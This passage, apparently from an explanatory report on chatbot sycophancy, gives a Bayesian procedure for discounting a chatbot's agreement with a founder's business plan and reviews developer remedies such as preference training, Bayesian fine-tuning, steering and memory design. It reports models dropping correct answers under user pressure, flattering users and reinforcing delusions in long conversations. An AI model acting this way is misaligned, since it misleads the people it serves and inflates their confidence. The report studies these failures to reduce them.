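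Sounding unsure doesn't solve the problem either. Parikh found that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?" in 103 models, by 27 points on average. Dubois and colleagues, by contrast, found more sycophancy towards users who sounded surer. The two studies used different sentences and measures, so it isn't clear which result would hold in an ordinary chat. Leaving the opinion out is safer than looking for the right way to express it.

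Even a neutral question can lead a model to say yes. The models said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. Parikh asked about both names in each pair, so a model asked about each separately would approve of both at least 42% of the time (71 + 71 − 100). When the question named both options and asked whether one was better, the models said yes only 31% of the time. The founder will probably learn more if she asks whether opening the shop is better than keeping her job, rather than whether she should open it.

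### Writing down a number first

Changing the question addresses only feedback from the user's opinion, so a fuller procedure would also need to address repetition and missing evidence. A reasonable one has five steps, though nobody appears to have tested whether following all of them leaves people calibrated.

Before she opens the chat, the founder should write down how confident she is and why. She can then see how much her confidence has changed and recognise her own reasons if the chatbot repeats them.

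The evidence for this step is only by analogy. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could consult an AI that was usually wrong. They answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without the AI, and some who would have been right on their own gave wrong answers after asking it. Writing down an answer before asking would at least have kept a record of what they first thought.

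A record doesn't protect anyone by itself, since Batista and Griffiths's participants also gave a rating first and many still became overconfident. The founder might also become attached to her first number and ignore good evidence that it was wrong.

### Asking neutrally in a fresh session

Next, she should open a new session with the chatbot's memory switched off, give the facts of the plan and ask a question that doesn't reveal what she hopes to hear. The chatbot then won't see her earlier enthusiasm or its own earlier agreement.

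There is direct evidence that this changes the replies, but none that it improves users' beliefs. Besides the studies of wording, Jain et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. found that a profile of the user made most models more agreeable.

Neutral wording can fail if her hopes show in details such as the shop's name, its slogan and the colour of the sign. Attributing the plan to someone else may help only a little, since changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had the smallest effect in Dubois and colleagues' tests. Neutral wording also can't correct a chatbot that approves of nearly every plan, and asking again in fresh sessions mostly repeats the same judgment.

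### Asking for the strongest contrary case

In another fresh session, she should ask for the strongest case that the plan will fail. The answer to her first question may leave out true facts that count against the plan, and she can't allow for facts she hasn't thought of.

The best evidence is again by analogy. Brenner and colleagues' participants corrected more for a missing legal argument once they had to think about it. But hearing objections doesn't guarantee better judgment, as the results for Batista and Griffiths's disconfirming chatbot suggest.

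The main danger is that she will treat the contrary case as a judgment that her plan is bad. A chatbot can write a case against any plan on request, so the existence of the case has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not lower her confidence. The case is useful because it gives her things to check.

She may also skip this step because, as in Hall and Hart's experiment, people tend to enjoy validation more than being challenged.

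### Listing only new evidence that she can check

She should then go through the replies and keep only the claims that are new to her and that she can confirm outside the chat. This removes her own reasons, the chatbot's repetitions and its praise. A hint about sources reduced double counting in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, but nobody seems to have tested a list like this with chatbot users.

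A list of true facts can still mislead a user if the chatbot chose them to please her. She can reduce this risk by writing down what she will check before she sees any answers, and then counting every answer, good or bad. If she checks the insurance cost, the supply of parts and winter demand, but drops the one that turns out badly, she introduces the same bias herself.

She also has to judge how much weight to give each fact. People tend to overreact to weak evidence, so she should ask how often she would have found each fact if the plan were going to fail. If the answer is nearly as often as if it were going to succeed, the fact belongs on the list but should hardly change her confidence.

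### Consulting a source with different errors

A second source adds most when it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first, but a second chatbot may make them too. Parikh's 106 models came from more than 20 vendors, and almost all of them agreed more with a stated preference. If the founder puts her opinion into both chats, both chatbots will probably lean towards it.

A shared lean is different from shared errors, and Parikh's choices had no right answers, so they can't show how often two models are wrong about the same thing. Shared errors matter because they make a second model's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose two honest chatbots are each right 80% of the time and the first says yes. If their errors are independent, a yes from the second has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, and in 10% of the cases where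 the first is right. It is still right 80% of the time overall. But it agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, so its yes has a ratio of only 1.5.

She could estimate the overlap by asking both chatbots about old shops whose fate she knows and counting how often both are wrong about the same shop. An accountant or a mechanic is more likely than a second chatbot to make different mistakes. Apart from Allan Brooks's case, the support for changing sources is mainly theoretical.

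This step fails if she keeps asking until someone agrees. If she asks three honest, independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time, 49% of failing plans will get a yes from at least one of them. She has to decide beforehand whom to ask, and count the noes too.

### The procedure applied to one claim

Suppose the founder is 60% confident that the shop will cover its costs in its first year, so her odds are 1.5 to 1. She writes down this estimate and her reasons: she sees electric bicycles everywhere, and her friends dislike their dealers.

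In a fresh session, she gives her costs and prices and asks whether such a shop is more likely to cover its costs or fall short. The chatbot says it will probably cover them. She can't tell how much the neutral wording has reduced the flattery, so she cautiously assumes the chatbot still flatters half the time and gives its answer a ratio of 1.5.

She then asks for the strongest opposing case. The chatbot mentions insurance for premises that store lithium batteries, manufacturers that won't sell parts to independent shops, and low demand in winter. She decides to check all three.

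The insurance quote is no higher than she had assumed. A high quote would have lowered her confidence, so this one should raise it slightly. Two of the four most common local brands refuse to supply her with parts. She thinks this is three times as likely if the shop will fall short as if it won't. A repair-shop owner in another city shows her monthly takings that dip less in winter than she had feared.

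Finally, she asks a second chatbot and her accountant. The chatbot also says yes, but she expects it to share most of the first chatbot's errors. The accountant, who hasn't heard what she hopes or what the chatbots said, thinks the shop will cover its costs. She would normally give the accountant's yes a ratio of 3, but she lowers it to 2 because the accountant relied partly on the insurance quote and the winter figures, which she has already counted.

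| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1.5 | 60% |
| First chatbot says yes | 1.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Contrary case, before any checking | 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Ordinary insurance quote | 1.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Two brands won't supply parts | 1/3 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Small winter dip | 1.5 | 1.35 | 57% |
| Second chatbot says yes | 1.2 | 1.62 | 62% |
| Accountant says yes | 2 | 3.24 | 76% |

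She ends more confident than she began, but far less confident than if she had kept asking for agreement and counted each yes as new evidence. Ten yeses, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have taken her from 60% to 99%.

The 76% is only as accurate as her estimates of the ratios. If the two chatbots' answers provided no evidence and the accountant's yes deserved a ratio of 1.3, she should be at 54%. She should use a range of 54% to 76% and look for the evidence that would narrow it most. This is probably more information about parts, since the refusals changed her odds more than any other item and she could still find another supplier.

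## What developers can change in the model

The founder's procedure is laborious because a yes from her chatbot is such weak evidence. A developer can make it stronger by making the chatbot flatter less often. Suppose again that its honest judgment is right 80% of the time. When it flatters half the time, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise her confidence from 50% to 60%. If the developer cuts the sycophancy rate π from 0.5 to 0.1, the ratio becomes

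[0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8] / [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2] = 0.82 / 0.28 ≈ 2.9

and a yes should raise her confidence to 75%. She would also hear objections to 72% of doomed plans instead of 40%.

Lowering π would help even a founder who has never heard of sycophancy, whereas a warning helps only if it changes how she reasons. If she takes every yes as honest, the first one raises her confidence to 80%. That is 20 points too high when π is 0.5, but only about 5 when π is 0.1. Lowering π wouldn't stop her from counting the same yes ten times, though.

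Some ways of reducing sycophancy would not help her. A chatbot that never changed its answer would never give in to her, but it would also ignore three months of takings from a market stall. Developers need a model whose agreement depends on the merits of the plan and that changes its answer when she brings evidence.

### Yielding and updating

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure these two behaviours separately. In *unsupported yielding*, a model drops a correct answer because the user disagrees, even though the user has offered no new information. In what they call rational updating, a model corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. This is looser than the Bayesian sense of the term, so "updating on evidence" is a clearer name here.

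Researchers tested four small open models on questions about facts, common misconceptions and arithmetic. After each answer, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a note supporting the right one.

| Model | Drops a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer given evidence | Chance that a changed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 46% |
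| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 76% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that users challenge right answers without support as often as they challenge wrong answers with evidence. When one of the Llama models changes its answer, the user learns almost nothing about whether her challenge was correct.

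Ma and colleagues judge a change by whether the new answer is right. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for judging it by the support available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can happen to be true. Their standard is also fairer for the founder's chatbot, because nobody will know for years whether her shop lasts.

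### Checking a model against its own probabilities

*BASIL* shows how to apply such a standard when the right answer is unknown. The researchers ask a model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely that evidence would be if it did not. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate from the model's own estimates the probability it should assign to the outcome after seeing the evidence.

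Suppose a model gives the founder's shop a 50% chance of lasting, and puts the probability of good takings from a market stall at 60% if the shop will last and 30% if it will fail. If the takings are good, its estimate should rise to 67%. The researchers would ask for its actual estimate in three ways: with nobody's opinion in the message, with a named stranger's opinion that the shop will last, and with the same opinion introduced by "I believe".

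If the model answers 70%, 73% and 85%, the rise to 73% after the stranger's opinion shows how much weight it gives to any opinion. The further rise to 85% occurs only because the opinion is the user's, and *BASIL* counts this part as sycophancy. The model's distance from its own Bayesian answer has also grown, from 3 points to 18. But if it had said 55% at first and 65% after hearing the user's opinion, sycophancy would have moved it closer to the Bayesian answer by luck. *BASIL* found this pattern in models that reacted too weakly to evidence, so a smaller error doesn't always mean that a model is reasoning better.

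The user's opinion had more effect than a stranger's in all six models tested. The extra effect multiplied the odds a model gave by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model (both figures are converted from the paper's logarithms).

The standard has two limits. A model can be consistent with its own estimates and still be wrong if those estimates are bad. The Bayesian answer also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gives reasonable weight to an expert user's view will appear to be making an error.

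When someone wants a second opinion, a chatbot may be right to leave the person's own evidence out of its answer. Suppose a founder's evidence justifies odds of 2 to 1, and the chatbot has separate evidence that also justifies 2 to 1. Combining the two, the chatbot correctly reports odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If she then treats that answer as independent and multiplies it by her own odds, she gets 8 to 1, or 89%, because she has counted her own evidence twice. The chatbot would serve her better by reporting the odds from its own evidence and the combined odds separately.

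### Training on preferences and examples

Human raters often prefer replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to agree. However, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and Zehr (2026) tested three open models at each major stage of training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before preference training began, once the models had learned to predict text and imitate examples of good replies. Preference training may still make it worse, but cleaning up the preferences is unlikely to remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose auditing both the preference data and the written criteria that automated judges use to score replies.

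Developers can also train a model directly not to yield. Ma and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. In one version, the better reply kept a correct answer when the user pushed back.

This version reduced yielding on all four sets of questions for three of the four models. In nine of those twelve cases, the model also got worse at updating on evidence, by at least one of two measures. Some of the losses were small. Llama 3.1's largest loss was on a fact-checking test, where yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points and correction of wrong answers fell by 53.7.

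Those changes would make the model's changes of mind less informative. If the model started from the rates that Ma and colleagues measured on a separate set of similar questions, yielding would fall from about 91% to 58%, and correction from 80% to 26%. A test that measured only yielding would show a large improvement, but by the calculation used in the table, a changed answer would be right 31% of the time instead of 47%.

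The trade-off didn't appear on questions about obscure people and things, where the same training cut Llama 3.1's yielding by 41.9 points and improved its updating by about 10. Qwen3 seldom yielded to begin with, and the training raised its yielding on all four sets.

In some cases, training a model only to update on evidence had the opposite side effect, making it yield more. On arithmetic problems, this training raised Llama 3.1's correction rate by 15 points and its yielding by 11.7. Training on both aims worked better, but the two behaviours did not both improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. These experiments can't show whether any of the models would have resisted a misleading note, because the evidence always supported the right answer.

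*BASIL* rewards consistency instead of firmness. One method, BayesSFT, trains a model to imitate the 600 of its answers that came closest to its own Bayesian standard. The other, BayesDPO, trains it to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers. The table shows how much an opinion multiplied the odds Llama 3.2 1B gave.

| | A stranger's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's | Total effect of the user's opinion |
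|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.96 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| After BayesSFT | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| After BayesDPO | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced the extra weight the model gave to a user's opinion over a stranger's. But BayesSFT did so partly by making the model more responsive to strangers, so the model's total response to a user's opinion fell much less. When the researchers asked each question five times, the total even rose from 1.7 to 2.2 after BayesSFT, but fell to 1.4 after BayesDPO. If a founder says "I believe", the model's answer would still partly reflect her own opinion.

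With *inoculation prompting*, developers instead leave flattering examples in the training data but add an instruction to each, such as "agree with the user even when the user is wrong". The model learns to flatter when it sees that instruction, and so should flatter less when the instruction is absent. This might do less harm to updating, because the method doesn't reward the model for keeping its position. That advantage could be lost if the flattering examples include some justified changes of mind, which the model then learns to make only on request. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues tested this method.

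### Warmth

Developers can make a model more sycophantic while trying to improve something else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Ma and colleagues cite this result as evidence that these traits are hard to change one at a time.

Lower accuracy and more flattery both make a chatbot's yes weaker evidence. If warmth training lowered the accuracy of the chatbot's honest judgment from 80% to 70% and raised π from 0.5 to 0.6, the likelihood ratio of its approval would fall from 1.5 to 1.2. In this hypothetical example, two modest changes remove more than half of what the founder could learn from a yes.

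Training a model to be warm can change its verdicts as well as its tone. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm reply swayed people no more than a neutral one, because their experiment varied the tone and kept the verdict the same. A developer therefore can't undo the damage by asking the finished model to sound more businesslike, unless that also changes its verdicts.

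### Instructions and internal steering

The easiest remedy to apply is a *system prompt*, a standing instruction the developer places before every conversation. Dubois and colleagues found that an instruction against sycophancy helped less than having the model restate the user's message as a question. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared several remedies on three models, and the two that focused on the model's reasoning reduced sycophancy most. It also concluded that weaker models may be limited by gaps in their knowledge, since a model with low confidence in an answer has little basis for disagreeing with a confident user.

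Developers with access to a model's internal workings can also use *steering* to make some behaviour more or less likely without retraining the model. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) measured how strongly particular words in a message, such as a claim by someone with authority, influenced the reply, and used the result to guide steering. Sycophancy fell in all 30 configurations tested, with the best result a drop from 96% to 25%.

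A fall of that size could mean that the model had become better at judging suggestions or just less likely to change its answers. To find out which, Shapira and colleagues gave models the same suggestion from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a wrong answer.

Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Both models were about 1.3 times as likely to follow the source as the user, so by that measure Opus was no better at telling a good source from a weak one. Opus looks far less sycophantic when only the user's suggestions are counted, but it adopted fewer suggestions from both. It may have been more confident in its answers, which could be reasonable if they were usually right.

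Testing a single model before and after a remedy avoids that problem. System prompts that warned only about deferring to the user also made models less willing to follow trustworthy sources, as did steering in open models. Remedies that reduced deference to the user more also tended to reduce willingness to follow trustworthy sources more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the leading commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

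### Why the two behaviours are hard to separate

Shapira and colleagues suggest that models give in on questions of fact mostly because they give the user's claim too much weight as evidence. In their tests, models moved further towards a false claim when it came from a more credible source, and usually sided with that source when the user disagreed with it. Telling models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference to how much they deferred to the user. This last result is weaker than it looks, because in both versions of the test the model was told that its score depended only on being correct, so it had little to gain from pleasing the user.

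The researchers tested whether sycophancy and accepting valid corrections depend on the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In each of two open models with billions of weights, they set to zero 1,000 of the weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new kinds of pressure, while general abilities stayed close to normal. But the models also became less likely to correct a mistake when a reliable source pointed it out, although the researchers had used no such cases to choose the weights.

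They then chose 1,000 weights again, using only cases where a model followed a reliable source. About a third were also in the first set. Repeating the original search with different examples reproduced 70% to 85% of its weights, so the one-third overlap is substantial but far from complete.

Ma and colleagues used a different method and found more overlap. On one set of questions, yielding and updating shared 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential neurons. The activation patterns for the two behaviours also pointed in similar directions, with a typical similarity of 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Some of this similarity may come from the effect of receiving any second message, because the researchers compared each behaviour with a conversation in which the user sent none.

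Removing the shared part of the two patterns before steering raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36. In one of the better settings, Llama 3.1's yielding fell by 9.4 points and its correction rate rose by 1.5 to 4.5. The two behaviours can therefore be separated to some extent, but these gains are small and come from one set of multiple-choice questions. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) also tries to reduce sycophancy and stubbornness together, by steering a model's attention.

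All of this concerns questions of fact. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism makes a model praise a user's work too much or validate a user's conduct too readily. The founder's chatbot mainly gives excessive praise. A developer could stop a model from giving in about who composed a violin concerto without reducing its excessive praise for a bicycle shop.

### Changing what happens in the conversation

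Developers can also change what a chatbot shows the user and what it remembers. The remedy with the best evidence from human participants is to choose examples without regard to the user's guess. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, this helped far more people find the rule. The game drew its examples from a prepared list of sequences, but nobody has such a list for bicycle shops. A developer could approximate the remedy by having one model turn the founder's message into neutral search terms and a second model, which doesn't see her opinion, report what the search finds.

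Developers could also have the chatbot present several perspectives. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot limited to true facts caused fewer spirals but did not eliminate them, because it saw two facts and could pick which one to pass on. Requiring it to pass on both would remove that choice. Real chatbots choose from thousands of facts, so a developer might instead require one point on each side. But a fixed balance also misleads. In the simulation, encouraging and discouraging facts are equally strong, so one of each would always cancel out, however bad the plan was. In Brenner and colleagues' study, reading legal arguments from both sides made participants less sure of themselves, but this evidence is indirect because they were not talking to a chatbot.

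A chatbot could also ask questions before giving a verdict. If it asked the founder what rent she had been quoted and how many repairs she had already been paid for, it could judge more than her excitement. Asking might also reveal that she had no answers. This is only a proposal, and it would help only if the verdict depended on her answers.

Researchers have tried limiting models' memory, but apparently haven't tested how this affects anyone's confidence. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a stored profile of the user raised agreement more than anything else. Deleting the profile would also delete useful facts, such as the takings from the market stall. A better design might keep the facts and record where each came from, so the note about strong demand would read "the user believes demand is strong; not checked". Bhattacharjee and colleagues call for safeguards on memory but don't settle on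 one. In MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain calls separating personalisation from sycophancy "an important area of future work".

The chatbot's own earlier replies may need the same treatment. *The Dynamics of Delusion* compared the routes by which delusional content persisted in real conversations. The strongest was the chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies, ahead of its mirroring of the user. Stopping a chatbot from echoing users would leave that route open. To address it, developers could periodically have a fresh copy of the model judge the central claim without seeing earlier verdicts.

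Finally, a chatbot could label replies that add no new evidence. After the founder's sixth request for reassurance, the reply might be marked as based only on facts she supplied at the start. Enke and Zimmermann's hint about overlapping sources had much the same purpose and nearly eliminated the median error, but no one appears to have tried such labels in a chat. They could mislead the founder if she assumed that every unlabelled reply contained new evidence.

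*AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over long conversations with AI. The increase shrank or reversed when the researchers gave the model, rather than the user, a score after each turn showing how much of this language there was. This study is the nearest thing to a test, but it measured wording, so it can't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

### Testing over long conversations

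Developers have to notice sycophancy before they can fix it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, a second account of its 2025 rollback, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's tests before release did not specifically track sycophancy. User ratings are a poor substitute for such a test, since Naveed and Fain's participants gave their lowest ratings to the version that put accuracy first.

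Later in 2025, writing about users in distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. A model can therefore pass a test of single questions and still fail the founder in a conversation that lasts all evening.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study from outside OpenAI, had people read and take notes on long conversations between OpenAI's models and a user with delusional ideas. One reader found that GPT-4o became "more and more sycophantic" as the conversation went on. Notes on the newer GPT-5 were more favourable but mixed. One reader said it calmed the user's more delusional impulses, while another found that it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. A third initially thought GPT-5 was building up the delusion, but on rereading its elaborate replies found "the same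 thing over and over again".

Counting agreeable replies would miss that last problem, because each reply might look acceptable on its own. To catch it, developers would have to check how much new evidence each reply adds. The test should also give the model both empty objections and real evidence, early and late in the conversation and with memory switched on. FIGS already scores chatbots on both kinds of message, but its conversations last only ten turns.
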